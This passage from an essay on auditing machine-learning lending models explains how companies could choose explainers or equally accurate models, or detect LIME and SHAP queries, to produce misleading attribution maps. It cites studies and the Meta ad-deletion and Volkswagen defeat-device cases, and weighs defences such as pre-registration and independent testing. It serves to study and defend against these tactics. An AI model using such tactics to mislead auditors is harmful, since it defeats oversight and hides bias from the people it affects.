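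Selection cannot hide every bias. The lender's original model weights gender nine times as heavily as income, and most of the explainers would show that. Selection works best when a model uses gender moderately or through other fields. A lender with a crudely biased model might still have to falsify its map and face the costs in the table.

#### Fixing the method in advance

As with surrogates, a regulator could fix the explainer and its settings before anyone sees the results, and draw the reference data itself. This would take little effort and remove most of the lender's freedom to choose.

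The lender could still choose the model. Bordt and colleagues trained a linear regression and a random forest on the same diabetes data. The two models agreed on 94% of their predictions, but SHAP could give quite different explanations even where they agreed. Bordt and colleagues accept that a code review could find some deliberate attacks, but they ask how an examiner could object to the choice of one accurate model over another, or to a particular training setting.

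Chou and colleagues measured how often choosing a different model of similar accuracy could change a decision. They trained between 2,398 and 2,782 models per dataset and kept those whose prediction error was within 1% of a good reference model's. For 12.8% of applicants in a home-loan dataset and 48.5% in German Credit, at least one of those models reversed the reference model's decision. Requiring the models to pass several other performance and fairness checks reduced these shares to 9.3% and 35.0%. The experiment did not measure attributions, but someone who can search for a model that reverses a decision can also search for one whose attribution map suits them.

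An audit of the code and training data would not reveal such a search, because the chosen model does come from the disclosed code. Chou and colleagues conclude that the auditor would need the owner to register in advance how it will train and select models. None of the sectors they examined requires this, although researchers sometimes do it voluntarily. Registration would also be awkward for a lender that updates its model often. They recommend that such companies keep dated versions of their models, so that a customer can dispute the version that made the decision.

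Bordt and colleagues argue instead that an auditor who can query the model should ignore the owner's explanations and test the decisions directly, for example by comparing approval rates on independently collected data. This seems right for detecting a gap between men and women, where it makes most attacks on attribution maps irrelevant. It is less helpful for finding the cause of the gap, and an explanation that the auditor computes could still suggest which fields to investigate. Direct tests also depend on honest answers, so the auditor still needs a second source.

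### Documented cases

There seems to be no documented case of a company falsifying an attribution map or a surrogate to deceive an auditor. The costs may deter companies, but other explanations are at least as likely. Few regulators rely on attribution maps, so companies have had little reason to falsify them. Any that did may not have been caught. If 50 companies had done it and each had a 2% chance of public exposure, there would be a 36% chance that none had been exposed. Chou and colleagues say it may be impossible to tell how often the manipulation they studied happens.

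Companies have given outsiders a misleading view of their systems in other ways. A recent example is Meta's Ad Library, a public tool for searching advertisements on its platforms. Godinot and colleagues summarise a 2025 Reuters investigation, which found that Meta had identified the search terms Japanese regulators used to look for scam advertisements, then repeatedly run the same searches and deleted what they found. Japan did not impose the advertiser checks that Meta had feared, and the company added the tactic to a "general global playbook" for other countries, according to the Reuters report in Carrier Management (2025). Meta disputes this interpretation, saying in The Blaze's *Meta accused of deleting scam ads to dodge government regulation* that it removed the advertisements to get rid of scams, not to hide them.

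If Reuters is right, Meta acted like the lender that prepares fair answers for the auditor's cases, and it could do this because it saw the queries. Other discrepancies are harder to interpret. The two-source study cites differences between TikTok's official data interface and its public site during the 2024 European elections, but ordinary errors in the interface could also explain them.

Lafargue and colleagues compare dishonest audits with the Volkswagen emissions scandal. Volkswagen's software recognised when a diesel car was being tested in a laboratory and reduced its emissions until the test was over. The detector that recognises queries from LIME and SHAP works in much the same way.

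Volkswagen's emissions fraud began with cars sold around 2009 and became public in 2015, after researchers had measured emissions on the road. For about six years, the absence of a known case was no evidence that carmakers were honest. The fraud eventually cost Volkswagen tens of billions of dollars. Even a penalty that large did not deter it, presumably because the people responsible thought exposure was unlikely. The laboratory tests missed the fraud, and exposing it took a second source of measurements that the company didn't control.

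Auditors of a lender's explanations would find this harder. Anyone could buy one of the cars, drive it and measure its exhaust, and the software was inside every car sold. The lender's model stays on the lender's servers, and even an auditor who obtained it would have no correct attribution map to compare with the false one.
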